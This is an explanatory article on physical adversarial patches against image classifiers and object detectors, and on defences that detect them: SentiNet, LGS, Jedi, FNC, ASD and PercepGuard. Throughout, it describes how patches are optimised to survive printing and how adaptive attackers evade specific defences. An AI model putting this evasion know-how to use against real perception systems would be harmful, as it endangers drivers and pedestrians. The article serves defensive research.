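# Detecting adversarial patches and physical attacks instead of classifying through them

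## What does it mean to detect a physical attack instead of classifying through it?

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image, or a printed object, with a pattern that an attacker has optimised to make a vision model produce errors. The attacker can print the pattern and stick it on a road sign or wear it on a shirt. An attack is physical when the pattern is present in the real world and reaches the model through a camera. A physical attack requires no access to the camera or the computer behind it.

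The standard example of a physical attack is an altered stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers designed to look like graffiti on a real stop sign, then filmed it with a smartphone on a car driving towards it. Their classifier, a small network for seventeen kinds of American road sign, labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames, though it had labelled the clean sign correctly in every frame.

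A defender can respond in two ways. Robust classification requires the model to give the correct label, "stop", on every input the attacker is allowed to produce. Detection, or rejection, gives the model one extra output, an alarm written ⊥, and requires either the correct label or the alarm on every such input. The car may then not get the label "stop", but it does not act on "Speed Limit 45" either. In the usual setup, described in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), inputs without a warning go on to the rest of the system as normal, and inputs with a warning go to a fallback.

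Detecting a physical attack and classifying through it are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes a prevailing kind of defence that locates the patch, then masks it or paints over it before the main model runs. This defence detects the patch so that the model can still answer, so the fair test is whether the final answer is right. The same patch-finder could instead stop and raise an alarm, which would require a different test.

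### What the attacker may change

A threat model states what the attacker can do. For patches, Zhou and colleagues use the common one. Take an image $x$ and a grid $P$ of the same size, with ones inside the patch region and zeros everywhere else. The attacked image is

$$x' = (1-P)\odot x + P\odot z$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $z$ is any content the attacker likes. Outside the region nothing changes. Inside it there is no limit at all. The defender assumes a maximum size for the region but does not know where it will be. To get a feel for the numbers: in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square of 32 by 32 covers about 2% of the area and fits in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, and the attacker picks whichever is worst for the model.

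Much of the research on adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model errs) concerns a different attacker, who may change every pixel but only slightly. Formally, $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, meaning that no colour value changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With the common choice of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each value can shift by at most 8 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice. Such changes suit someone who can edit the image file. They are much less practical for someone who has to alter a physical object, because, as Eykholt and colleagues point out, a camera may not register differences that small, and nobody can edit the scenery behind a road sign. A patch attacker changes only one area but can change it by any amount, without trying to hide the change. A model hardened against small changes across the whole image has therefore not been shown to withstand a patch.

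The one-square model simplifies real attacks, overstating the attacker's power in one way and understating it in another. It assumes the attacker can set pixel values exactly, which a real attacker cannot do. But it also confines the attack to one small square, while the stop sign carried several stickers and a patterned shirt can cover most of a person's body. A guarantee for one square does not apply to either attack unless the square is large enough to contain everything the attacker added.

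### How a patch survives the camera

An adversarial image made for one exact view tends to stop working once someone prints it and photographs it from a slightly different angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by a method they named Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of optimising the image for a single view, the attacker optimises its average effect over many random views. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, wrote the version for patches as

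$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here $A$ applies a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of scale, to the patch $p$ and pastes it onto a training image $x$ at location $l$. The label the attacker wants is $\hat y$. The attacker starts with an initial pattern, pastes it onto a batch of images under random transformations, runs the model, and computes how each pixel of the patch should change to make $\hat y$ more likely. The attacker then updates the patch and repeats the process, keeping the model's weights fixed.

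Three additions help the attack survive printing and real-world conditions. A printability term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and a smoothness term penalises sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels. Eykholt and colleagues also combined the synthetic transformations with real photographs of the sign, taken at different distances, at different angles and in different light, because synthetic transformations alone may miss physical effects.

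In early work, Brown and colleagues optimised a sticker to work in any scene. When the printed sticker was placed on a table next to a banana, a classifier reported "toaster" with 99% confidence. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial texture over its whole surface, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) targeted images of people, who vary far more in appearance than stop signs do. They designed a patch, a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square held in front of the body, to hide its carrier from an object detector, which is a model that locates and names the objects in an image. On test photographs with the patch pasted in digitally, the share of people detected fell from 100% to 26.46%. A patch of random noise only lowered it to 87.14%, so most of the drop came from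 the pattern rather than from covering the body. They also filmed the printed patch, which seemed to work quite well when held in the right position, but they gave no success rate.

Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of camera views an attack must survive, the larger the change it generally needs. Brown and colleagues likewise needed a much larger patch for an attack meant to work on every image and at every location than others had needed for a single known image.

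### Misclassification, hiding and appearing

The sticker attack on the stop sign causes a misclassification, meaning that the classifier gives the wrong label to a sign already cropped from the picture. An object detector must locate objects as well as label them, which makes two more attacks possible. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there.

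Fooling a classifier does not automatically achieve either one. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made that point in its title, where "detectors" means object detectors. One reason is the number of predictions an attacker has to change. YOLOv2, a widely used object detector of the time, divides the image into 19 × 19 cells and proposes five boxes in each, for a total of 1,805. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to push the "stop sign" score below the reporting threshold in every box and keep it there as the car approaches and the sign moves from cell to cell.

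Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, hid a stop sign from YOLOv2 with stickers designed to minimise the highest stop-sign score anywhere in the image. The stickers worked in 85% of indoor video frames and 63.5% of outdoor ones. The researchers also had preliminary success with stickers that the model detected as stop signs where there were none. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, extended both kinds of attack to distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles up to 60° to either side, with success rates of up to 92.4%.

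Current hiding attacks target several stages of the object detector at once. The patch by Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, lowers the confidence scores, shifts the boxes away from the person, and disrupts the final step that deletes duplicate boxes. They argue that if an attack targets only one stage, the others can compensate.

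Attacks that hide an object are harder to detect than those that cause a misread sign or a phantom sign, because the output contains no wrong label for a detector to check. If an attack hides a pedestrian, the output looks just like that for an empty street, so the detector needs other evidence, such as the image itself.

### What the attacker knows

Two kinds of knowledge matter, knowledge of the model and knowledge of the defence, and it is easy to run them together.

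In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses the same division in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. A black-box attacker can query the model and watch its scores, or build the patch on a model they own and hope that it transfers. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a query-based attack on object detectors with a 77.5% suppression rate and a median patch area of 8.3%.

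As for the defence, a fixed attack uses a patch made without regard to it. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account and optimises against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives the strict definition: the attacker builds the attack after the defender has completely specified the defence, and only the threat model restricts it. Against a detector, the adaptive attacker has two things to achieve with one patch, a wrong output and no alarm. (The "adaptive" in the title of the black-box paper above refers to something else, a patch whose size adjusts to the image.)

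A white-box attack need not be adaptive. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* from patches optimised with full access to eleven object detectors, and tested the defences against adaptive attacks separately. A defence can do well against the benchmark patches and still do badly against adaptive attacks. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020.

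Passing such a test, adaptive or not, shows only that a defence withstood the attacks that were tried, so the defence is called empirical. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can succeed, whatever the attacker knows.

### Counting errors

A detector can fail in two ways. It can raise an alarm on a clean input, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs on which this happens. It can also miss an attack, which means that the attacked input gets a wrong answer and no alarm. Failing to flag a patch that doesn't change the answer is harmless, at least for this purpose.

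The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker causes the intended error. Eykholt and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly when clean, which excludes the model's ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model reads 90 of 100 clean signs correctly, and stickers make it misread 45 of those 90 as speed limit signs. The ASR is then 50%. If a detector flags 36 of those 45, only 9 attacks still succeed, and the ASR drops to 10%.

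The usual score for object detectors is average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. Lowering a detector's reporting threshold makes it find more of the real objects but also report more false ones, and AP summarizes this trade-off in one number. A successful hiding attack lowers AP. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, when eleven undefended object detectors were attacked, their AP for detecting people ranged from 4.56 for the weakest to 65.14 for the strongest. AP suits defences that remove the patch and still give an answer. It doesn't count alarms, so a system that misses the pedestrian but correctly reports an attack gets no credit.

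Success rates per frame can also mislead about how a whole car will behave. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published hiding attacks on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from one car model in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to unfamiliar models. The exact figure deserves some caution, because the tests were slow drives in good light and Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks without the original code, which had not been released.

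Memory is probably part of the explanation. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it, even when the researchers removed it from view for a minute. With this design, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. In an example from Wang and colleagues, both attacks work in half of the frames, but against the whole car the hiding attack succeeds 0% of the time and the appearing attack 100%.

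### When a detector counts as robust

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a definition that puts both kinds of failure into one condition. A detector is robust on an image if it gives the clean image its correct label, and gives every attacked version either that label or the alarm. Let $f$ be the model together with its detector, $y$ the correct label of the image $x$, and $\mathcal{A}(x)$ the set of all versions the attacker is allowed to produce. Then $f$ is robust on $x$ when

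$$f(x)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x')\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every } x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)$$

Tramèr takes $\mathcal{A}(x)$ to be the set of all inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. For patches, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of all images that the patch formula above can produce.

The first half of the condition requires the correct label on the clean image. Without it, a detector that answers ⊥ to every image would satisfy the definition and never let an attack through, but it would be useless. The requirement also means that a false alarm on a clean image counts against the detector exactly as much as an ordinary misclassification does.

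The second half is strict because of the word "every". Say a detector labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly, but on 20 of those 90, at least one possible patch produces a wrong label without raising an alarm. However many other patches it catches on those 20, the detector is robust on only 70 images. A test with a fixed set of patches therefore gives only an upper limit on this number, because a better attacker might find a patch that the test did not include.

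On the other hand, the definition counts every alarm on an attacked image as a success for the defense, so it doesn't cover an attacker who only wants to set off the alarm.

Tramèr proved that for attacks bounded by a distance, robust detection and robust classification are equivalent if we ignore computation and a factor of two in that distance. He notes that researchers had largely taken detection to be the easier task. A classifier that is robust to some attack already meets the condition for detection without ever using ⊥, so detection cannot be harder against the same attack. It also seems easier because the detector need not identify the sign underneath the stickers. Patches, moreover, sit in one place, and those that still work when photographed tend to be large and garish, although attackers have since learned to make patches that look like dogs or cartoons.

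## How does a detector find a patch in a single image?

A detector that has only one image can use the pixels, the model's output, and the model's intermediate computations, but it has no earlier frame or second camera to compare against. A patch tends to leave four kinds of trace in this data. It has an unusually strong influence on the output, its pixels have unusual statistics, it causes unusually strong activity inside the network, and it often looks like other patches.

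These traces come from what attackers usually need a patch to do, such as working on many images from a small area. The definition of a patch allows any content, so it doesn't guarantee any of these traces. Each method below therefore relies on an assumption about what an attacker cannot give up, and may miss a patch that violates that assumption.

Most published methods erase the patch and run the model on the edited image instead of raising an alarm, so their results usually measure the model's accuracy after erasing, not how often the patch is detected.

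### Influence on the prediction

A detector can't identify a patch only by its influence on the classifier's output, because ordinary objects are influential too. A sticker that makes a classifier report a toaster strongly affects the output, but so does the dog's face in a photograph of a dog. An early defence called Digital Watermarking erased the most influential region of every image, so on clean images it erased the object itself. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) reports that this defence reduced accuracy on clean images from 75.61% to 52.77% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

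*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) added a second test. An attacker who wants to reuse a patch needs it to work on many images, so SentiNet cuts out the influential region, pastes it onto other images, and checks whether the classifier gives them the same label as the original. A toaster patch will make the classifier report a toaster almost anywhere, while a dog's face pasted into the corner of a street scene will seldom make it report a dog.

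The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the image into segments along its natural edges, run the classifier on each segment, and keep the two most confident labels other than the original prediction. These are guesses at what else is in the picture.
2. Compute a heatmap of the regions that support the original prediction, and keep everything above 15% of the maximum.
3. Compute the same heatmap for the two other labels and subtract the overlap, so that the real object drops out of the suspicious region.
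4. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean test images and count how many of them now get the suspicious label.
5. Fill the same region with random noise, paste that onto the test images, and record the classifier's average confidence.

The heatmap comes from a standard technique called Grad-CAM. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map in the model's last pooling layer (a coarse grid showing where in the image feature $k$ is present), and let $y^c$ be the score for label $c$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of each grid and uses the result as a weight:

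$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

Cells with a high $L^c$ are those that push the score for $c$ up.

Step 5 uses noise because any region that covers most of a picture will change its label, simply by hiding what was there. If noise of the same shape leaves the classifier confident, the content of the region must be responsible for the change. Attacks therefore score high on both measurements. To set a threshold without any examples of attacks, SentiNet plots the two numbers for clean images only, fits a curve along the outer edge of those points, and flags any image that lies too far beyond the curve.

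Chou and colleagues tested this with the toaster patch, which covered about a quarter of the image. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 333 of those, or 98.5%, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. They also filmed a banana with and without a printed patch next to it. The patch fooled the undefended classifier in all 541 frames where it appeared. SentiNet detected 93.7% of these and raised false alarms on 9.8% of the 610 clean frames.

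They then attacked their own method. One attack optimised the patch to both fool the classifier and shrink its own heatmap. These goals conflicted, and at the best balance between them, patches achieved both on about 10% of images. Another attack tried to move the heat to a different part of the image, which worked when the attacker could alter every pixel but not when the changes stayed inside the patch. They ran no attack on the segmentation step and mostly argued that one would be difficult. This is decent evidence for a method of its time, but it comes from the people who built it, and a 10% success rate is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

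SentiNet assumes that a patch that works on one image will also work on others. A patch made for a single image may not, and Chou and colleagues list such patches as an open problem. Stickers for a stop sign are a plausible physical case, since they only have to work on stop signs. SentiNet can also miss large patches (above a ratio of about 0.35 to the image). When the researchers made these partly transparent, they fell below the decision curve and still fooled the classifier 90% of the time. Hiding attacks are another problem because they leave no suspicious label for SentiNet to trace back.

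### Pixel statistics

An approach that takes less compute is to search for statistically odd regions of the image without using the model. Such a detector can be placed in front of any model without changes.

The method by Naseer and colleagues, Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. At each pixel it computes the gradient magnitude

$$\|\nabla x\| = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial a}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial b}\right)^2}$$

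where $a$ and $b$ are the horizontal and vertical directions, and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across the image. Call the result $g$. LGS then goes through overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and keeps $g$ only in blocks where its average exceeds 0.1, setting it to zero elsewhere. Finally it multiplies each pixel by $1-\lambda g$, with $\lambda = 2.3$ in the main tests and the product $\lambda g$ capped at 1. Pixels in calm areas stay as they were, and any pixel in a flagged block with $g$ above about 0.43 turns black.

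Patches covering about 2% of the image cut the accuracy of an undefended classifier from 75.61% to 11.00%. With LGS, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic, accuracy was 70.90% on the attacked images and 71.05% on clean ones. But when Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, let the attacker optimise through the smoothing step, accuracy on another classifier fell to about 1%.

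LGS looks for sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, so it can miss a smooth patch. Attackers already have a reason to make patches smooth, because the smoothness term that helps a patch survive printing penalises those jumps.

#### Entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, used Shannon entropy instead, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a window are. If a fraction $p_i$ of the pixels has value $i$, then

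$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In a 16-pixel window of sky, 12 pixels might have one shade of blue and 4 another. The entropy is $-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 \approx 0.81$ bits. If a patch fills the window with 16 different values, each has probability 1/16 and the entropy is $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. With the usual 256 brightness levels and a large enough window, the maximum is 8 bits.

Entropy ignores how the pixels are arranged, so it picks up different patches than LGS does. A black and white chessboard has only 1 bit of entropy, although its gradients are as sharp as possible. A gentle ramp through 16 shades of grey has the full 4 bits but hardly any gradient.

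Tarchoun and colleagues compared windows of 50 by 50 pixels and found that the mean entropy of patches was at least about 30% higher than that of natural images. They also tracked a patch during optimisation. It began as a uniform square, and its entropy soon rose to near that of random noise. They attribute the high entropy to the amount of information a patch must hold in a small area to fool a model in many different scenes.

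Some natural scenery has high entropy too, so Jedi adjusts its threshold to the image:

$$\text{threshold} = \mu_{\text{clean}} + (w_{\text{tolerance}} + w_{\text{image}})\,\sigma_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{clean}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in known clean images, $w_{\text{tolerance}}$ reflects how much risk the defender accepts, and $w_{\text{image}}$ depends on the entropy of the current image. Windows whose entropy exceeds the threshold usually form an incomplete blob. Jedi discards scattered fragments, which tend to be natural edges, and passes the rest to a small autoencoder trained on masks of likely patch shapes and positions. The autoencoder expands the blob into a full patch shape. Jedi then paints over that area with colours from its surroundings.

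Jedi's results depend heavily on the scene. Tarchoun and colleagues count a patch as located if the overlap between the mask and the true patch is more than half of their combined area. Jedi located 87% to 93% of patches in three of the four tests in their main table. In the fourth, which used natural-looking patches in outdoor photographs of people, it located 38.80%, against 73.11% for LGS. In their conclusion, they give the range as 85.3% to 93.5%, which leaves out the fourth test. Object detection scores also differed between indoor and outdoor images. Against an ordinary, unnatural-looking patch, Jedi raised AP from 39.60 to 88.21 indoors, close to the clean score of 91.47. Outdoors, it raised AP from 12.17 to only 28.03, compared with a clean score of 53.22. Disorder is probably harder to find against foliage and city streets.

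An attacker who knows about Jedi would try to make a patch with low entropy. Tarchoun and colleagues made such patches by pausing the optimisation at regular intervals and merging similar colours until the patch was under an entropy limit. The patches partly escaped detection, but their success rate fell from 64% to 8%. The researchers suggest from this that patches may inherently need high entropy, but acknowledge that they have not proved it.

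I would not lean on that suggestion too heavily.

The test used one attack on one classification task, and merging colours is a crude way to lower entropy. Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers were plain black and white, yet the classifier still misread the sign in most frames. Those stickers only had to work on one classifier and one sign, so they may have needed less information than a patch meant for any scene.

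#### Two methods from 2026

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into windows of about 50 pixels and computes the mutual information between each window and its neighbours, meaning how much the pixel values in one window reveal about those in another. An isolation forest then identifies the outlying windows. This algorithm splits the data at one value after another and treats a point as an outlier if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. PatchBlock replaces each outlying window with a simplified version that keeps 85% to 90% of the original information.

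Against the toaster patch, PatchBlock raised the accuracy of a standard classifier from 3.0% to 68.65%, compared with 79.45% on clean images. It took about 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop and 0.32 seconds on a small embedded board. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they report no attack optimised against it, so the figures measure only its performance against patches that weren't designed to evade it.

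*Spectral decomposition* is the basis of the Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), from *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. ASD measures contrast at several scales using a wavelet transform. It converts the image to greyscale, with values from 0 to 1, and takes each block of four pixels, $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$. For each block it computes

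$$D^h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad D^v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad D^d=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

which capture left-right, up-down and diagonal contrast. The strength of the block is $\sqrt{(D^h)^2+(D^v)^2+(D^d)^2}$. ASD smooths these strengths over neighbouring blocks and flags those above 0.17. It then shrinks the image by half and repeats the process to find coarser patterns, doubling the threshold each time because the transform doubles the values. Finally it blurs every flagged area and runs the object detector.

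In a black and white chessboard, $a=d=1$ and $b=c=0$, so the strength is 1 and ASD blurs the pattern. If the squares are two similar greys, 0.55 and 0.45, the strength is only 0.1 and the pattern stays. ASD relies on patches needing strong contrast, so it can leave a low-contrast patch unblurred.

The researchers tried this attack along with two others. On an ordinary object detector, an AdvPatch attack (the cardboard patch of Thys and colleagues) lowered AP to 36.99. With ASD in place, an attacker who optimised through the whole defence lowered AP to 71.68, and one who also penalised strong wavelet values lowered it to 71.85. Restricting the patch to a narrow band of greys lowered AP further, to 58.78. Patterns covering a person's clothes lowered it much further, to 15.86 for one kind and 4.71 for another.

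ASD did much better in front of an adversarially trained object detector, which is trained on attacked images so that small pixel changes no longer cause errors. That detector alone scored 55.46 against the patch. With ASD, its worst score across the three attacks was 88.00. ASD is meant to remove high-contrast patterns, and the detector is meant to resist low-contrast ones.

The theoretical argument for this pairing depends on the claim that weak wavelet values imply small pixel changes, which is false. Painting a black shirt plain white changes every pixel of the shirt as much as possible but creates contrast only at the edges. The paper proves only the converse, that if a pattern changes no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$, its wavelet values at level $i$ are at most $2^i\varepsilon$. The support for the pairing therefore comes from the experiments, which are encouraging and in which a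 detector gets its best results with help from a robust model.

### Activity inside the network

Yu and colleagues looked for signs of a patch inside the classifier. Many image classifiers end with a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image, and average them before choosing a label. A patch covers only a few of these regions, so its feature vectors have to outweigh all the others to change the label.

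As a simplified example, suppose the grid has 7 × 7 = 49 cells. In 45 of them the vector has length 1 and points towards "stop". The patch controls the other 4, which point towards "speed limit". To make the average point towards "speed limit", the attacker needs those 4 vectors to have a combined length of more than 45, or an average of more than 11.25 each. In a real network the patch also affects neighbouring cells, and ordinary cells do not all agree, so the patch's vectors don't have to be as long relative to the others. For a patch covering 5% of the image, Yu and colleagues estimated that the largest change to any vector must be at least 2.2 times the average length of the clean vectors. This held for 99.2% of the images they tested.

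Their defence, Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), shortens any vector that is too long. It replaces the vector $f_{ij}$ in cell $(i,j)$ with

$$g_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}}{\|f_{ij}\|}\min\big(\|f_{ij}\|,\ \alpha\,\overline{\|f\|}\big)$$

where $\overline{\|f\|}$ is the average length across the grid and $\alpha$ is about 1.0 to 1.1. The direction stays the same, so the patch still gets its vote, but no longer a vote worth several others. FNC does this at many layers, because the excess builds up with depth.

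The attacker in the tests had full knowledge of the clipping. Accuracy on the attacked images rose from 0.3% to 59.6% for one standard classifier, while accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to 73.3%. This is stronger evidence than there is for most of the pixel methods. The result is to be expected because, although the attacker can change the patch's colours freely, it is hard to fool the classifier without the patch outweighing the rest of the image.

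FNC assumes that the patch's effect is concentrated in a few cells and that the model averages over the grid. A long, thin patch spreads its effect, and one four times as wide as it was high lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 55.4%. Patches optimised for a single image lowered it to 50.6%. Object detectors fit these assumptions even less well, because they make predictions for separate places in the image, so a patch need not outweigh the whole scene. APE, a related method for object detectors, also clips internal values, but in the ASD paper's adaptive tests on an ordinary object detector, it raised AP against the cardboard patch only from 36.99 to 47.96.

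FNC does not flag attacked images. Yu and colleagues found a clear margin between the lengths of the longest vectors in clean and attacked images, so a threshold on that length could flag attacks, but they did not test this.

### Learned appearance

The methods so far use a property that a researcher chose by hand. A network can instead learn what patches look like from many examples. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) states the assumption behind this approach, that patches vary but tend to be highly textured and to look different from natural images. The method finds the patch and repaints it with mean pixel values.

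Several other methods also train a network to locate patches. SAC, short for Segment and Complete, trains a segmentation network to mark each pixel as patch or not. Ad-YOLO trains an object detector to put boxes around patches as well as people. NAPGuard trains a separate patch detector on a dataset built for that task, and is designed to handle patches that look natural.

Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested how well such learning carries over to new patches. They pasted ten published patches onto photographs, used an existing vision network to extract features from each image, and trained a simple classifier on those features to tell patched images from clean ones. The classifier outputs only whether an image contains a patch, not where it is. When the training and test images contained the same patch, the best combination of features and classifier was right about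 99% of the time. When they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best combination was right 79.9% of the time on one image collection and 76.9% on the other. Adding ordinary image noise lowered accuracy by another five or six percentage points.

Kumar and Agarwal rightly warn that the 99% figure can give a false sense of security, because a defender cannot know what patches attackers will make in the future. Even the lower figures may be too high, since none of the ten patches had been optimised to avoid the detector.

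Adaptive tests in the ASD paper gave similar results, though not in every case. The hardened object detector had an AP of 55.46 against the cardboard patch, and adding SAC left it unchanged, which suggests that SAC's segmentation network hardly responded to these patches. Adding NAPGuard instead raised AP to 82.13. NAPGuard did not improve AP against clothes covered in an adversarial pattern, perhaps because there is no separate patch to put a box around.

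Some methods do not train on patches. PAD uses a general segmentation model, which can outline objects of any kind, and looks for a region that does not fit its surroundings. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models that have learned to reproduce clean images. These models should reconstruct an attacked image poorly where the patch is, so a large difference between the image and its reconstruction indicates the patch's location. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to an image and then removes it.

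These methods do not require knowledge of what patches look like, but they assume that a patch looks out of place. That assumption is weaker when a patch resembles a dog or a cartoon, or when an attacker optimises the patch to be easy to rebuild. An unusual poster or shirt print may also be hard to rebuild, so the methods can mistake it for an attack.

### Raising an alarm or erasing the patch

Of the methods above, SentiNet and the classifier by Kumar and Agarwal raise an alarm. LGS, Jedi, FNC, ASD, PatchBlock and PatchZero suppress what they find and still let the main model make its prediction. The ASD paper groups SAC and NAPGuard with the methods that mask the patch before the main model runs.

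The difference between erasing a suspicious region and raising an alarm about it matters most on clean images. If an eraser blurs some gravel by mistake, the model will usually still recognise the car parked on it, but a detector that flags the same gravel has raised a false alarm. PatchBlock is an extreme case because its algorithm selects a fixed share of the windows in every image as outliers, whether or not there is a patch. This does little harm when the next step only mildly simplifies those windows, but an alarm triggered by them would go off on every image.

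A defense that removes patches can also be used to detect them. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a variant of Jedi called Jedi-detect, which runs the classifier on the original image and again after painting over the suspicious area. It reports an attack if the two labels differ and otherwise returns the label. Painting over a harmless area, such as gravel, therefore causes a false alarm only if it changes the label, and a patch that fails to fool the model sets off no alarm.

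The comparison can still fail in two ways. If Jedi paints over the stop sign in a clean image, the label changes and the detector raises a false alarm. If Jedi misses enough of a real patch, both runs give the same wrong label and the detector raises no alarm. An attacker can aim for the second outcome. *Jujutsu* (2021), which uses a heatmap of influence to find patches and then masks them, tests patches optimised to keep working with 50% or 75% of their area covered.

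Fixed thresholds give the attacker another target. *Saliuitl* (2025) criticises earlier defences for relying on fixed thresholds for entropy or hidden-layer activity. In the grey patch attack on ASD, for example, the attacker needed only the threshold of 0.17 to work out which range of greys would avoid detection.

Naseer and colleagues argued in 2018 that detection should come first, although their own method erases patches. They reasoned that an attacker with unlimited freedom inside the patch can defeat any repair, but that the more the attacker changes, the less the image resembles normal ones and the easier it should be to detect. The three methods from 2026 do not settle whether this is right. ASD was tested against adaptive attacks, but it erases patches instead of raising an alarm. Kumar and Agarwal's classifier raises alarms but was not tested against adaptive attacks, and PatchBlock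 neither raises alarms nor was tested against such attacks.

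## Can other frames, sensors or models reveal an attack?

A car approaching a stop sign films it for several seconds, may run more than one model on each frame, and often carries sensors besides the camera. A patch that makes one model misread one frame may not fool the other models or sensors, or the same model on other frames. A consistency check compares two descriptions of the same scene that should agree and raises an alarm if they conflict.

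The weak point of detectors that search a single image is that they depend on what patches look like. A check against another frame, sensor or model avoids this dependence, but it needs a second description of the scene that the attack has left intact or at least damaged differently.

### Comparing frames

Comparing each frame directly with the previous one does little against a printed patch, because a sticker on a car moves with the car. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) make this criticism of an earlier defence that looked for irregular motion between frames. They instead check whether an object's movement matches its label.

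PercepGuard, a detector by Man and colleagues, works on the output of an object detector and a tracker, which links the boxes around one object in successive frames. The box in frame $i$ is $b_i=(x_i,y_i,h_i,w_i)$, which gives its centre, height and width. A small recurrent network processes the boxes one at a time, updating a running summary, and predicts the object's class from the boxes alone. Man and colleagues trained it on ordinary driving, so it needs no examples of attacks. Once the track is about five frames long, PercepGuard raises an alarm if $c'\neq c$, where $c$ is the object detector's label and $c'$ is the network's.

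Suppose a patch on the back of a car makes the object detector report a person. In a single frame, the detection could be a real pedestrian crossing in front of a waiting car. Over several frames, a pedestrian would move across the image, while the car ahead would stay near the middle and its bounding box would stay wide.

PercepGuard raised false alarms on 5% of tracked objects in BDD100K, a large collection of dashcam videos. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a scene with ten tracked objects would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%.

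The researchers then pasted patches digitally onto the recorded cars to make the model label them as people. PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of the patches that changed the label when the attacker didn't try to evade it. An adaptive attacker also optimised the patch to give the car a bounding box like a person's. In a frame of 416 by 416 pixels, the detection rate was 98.74% for patches of 20 by 20 but fell to 85.67% for patches of 60 by 60, which give the attacker more room to reshape the box. With the larger patches, 12.55% of all attempts changed the label without an alarm. When the attacker could alter everything except the sky, as a very powerful projector might, the detection rate fell to 42.35%.

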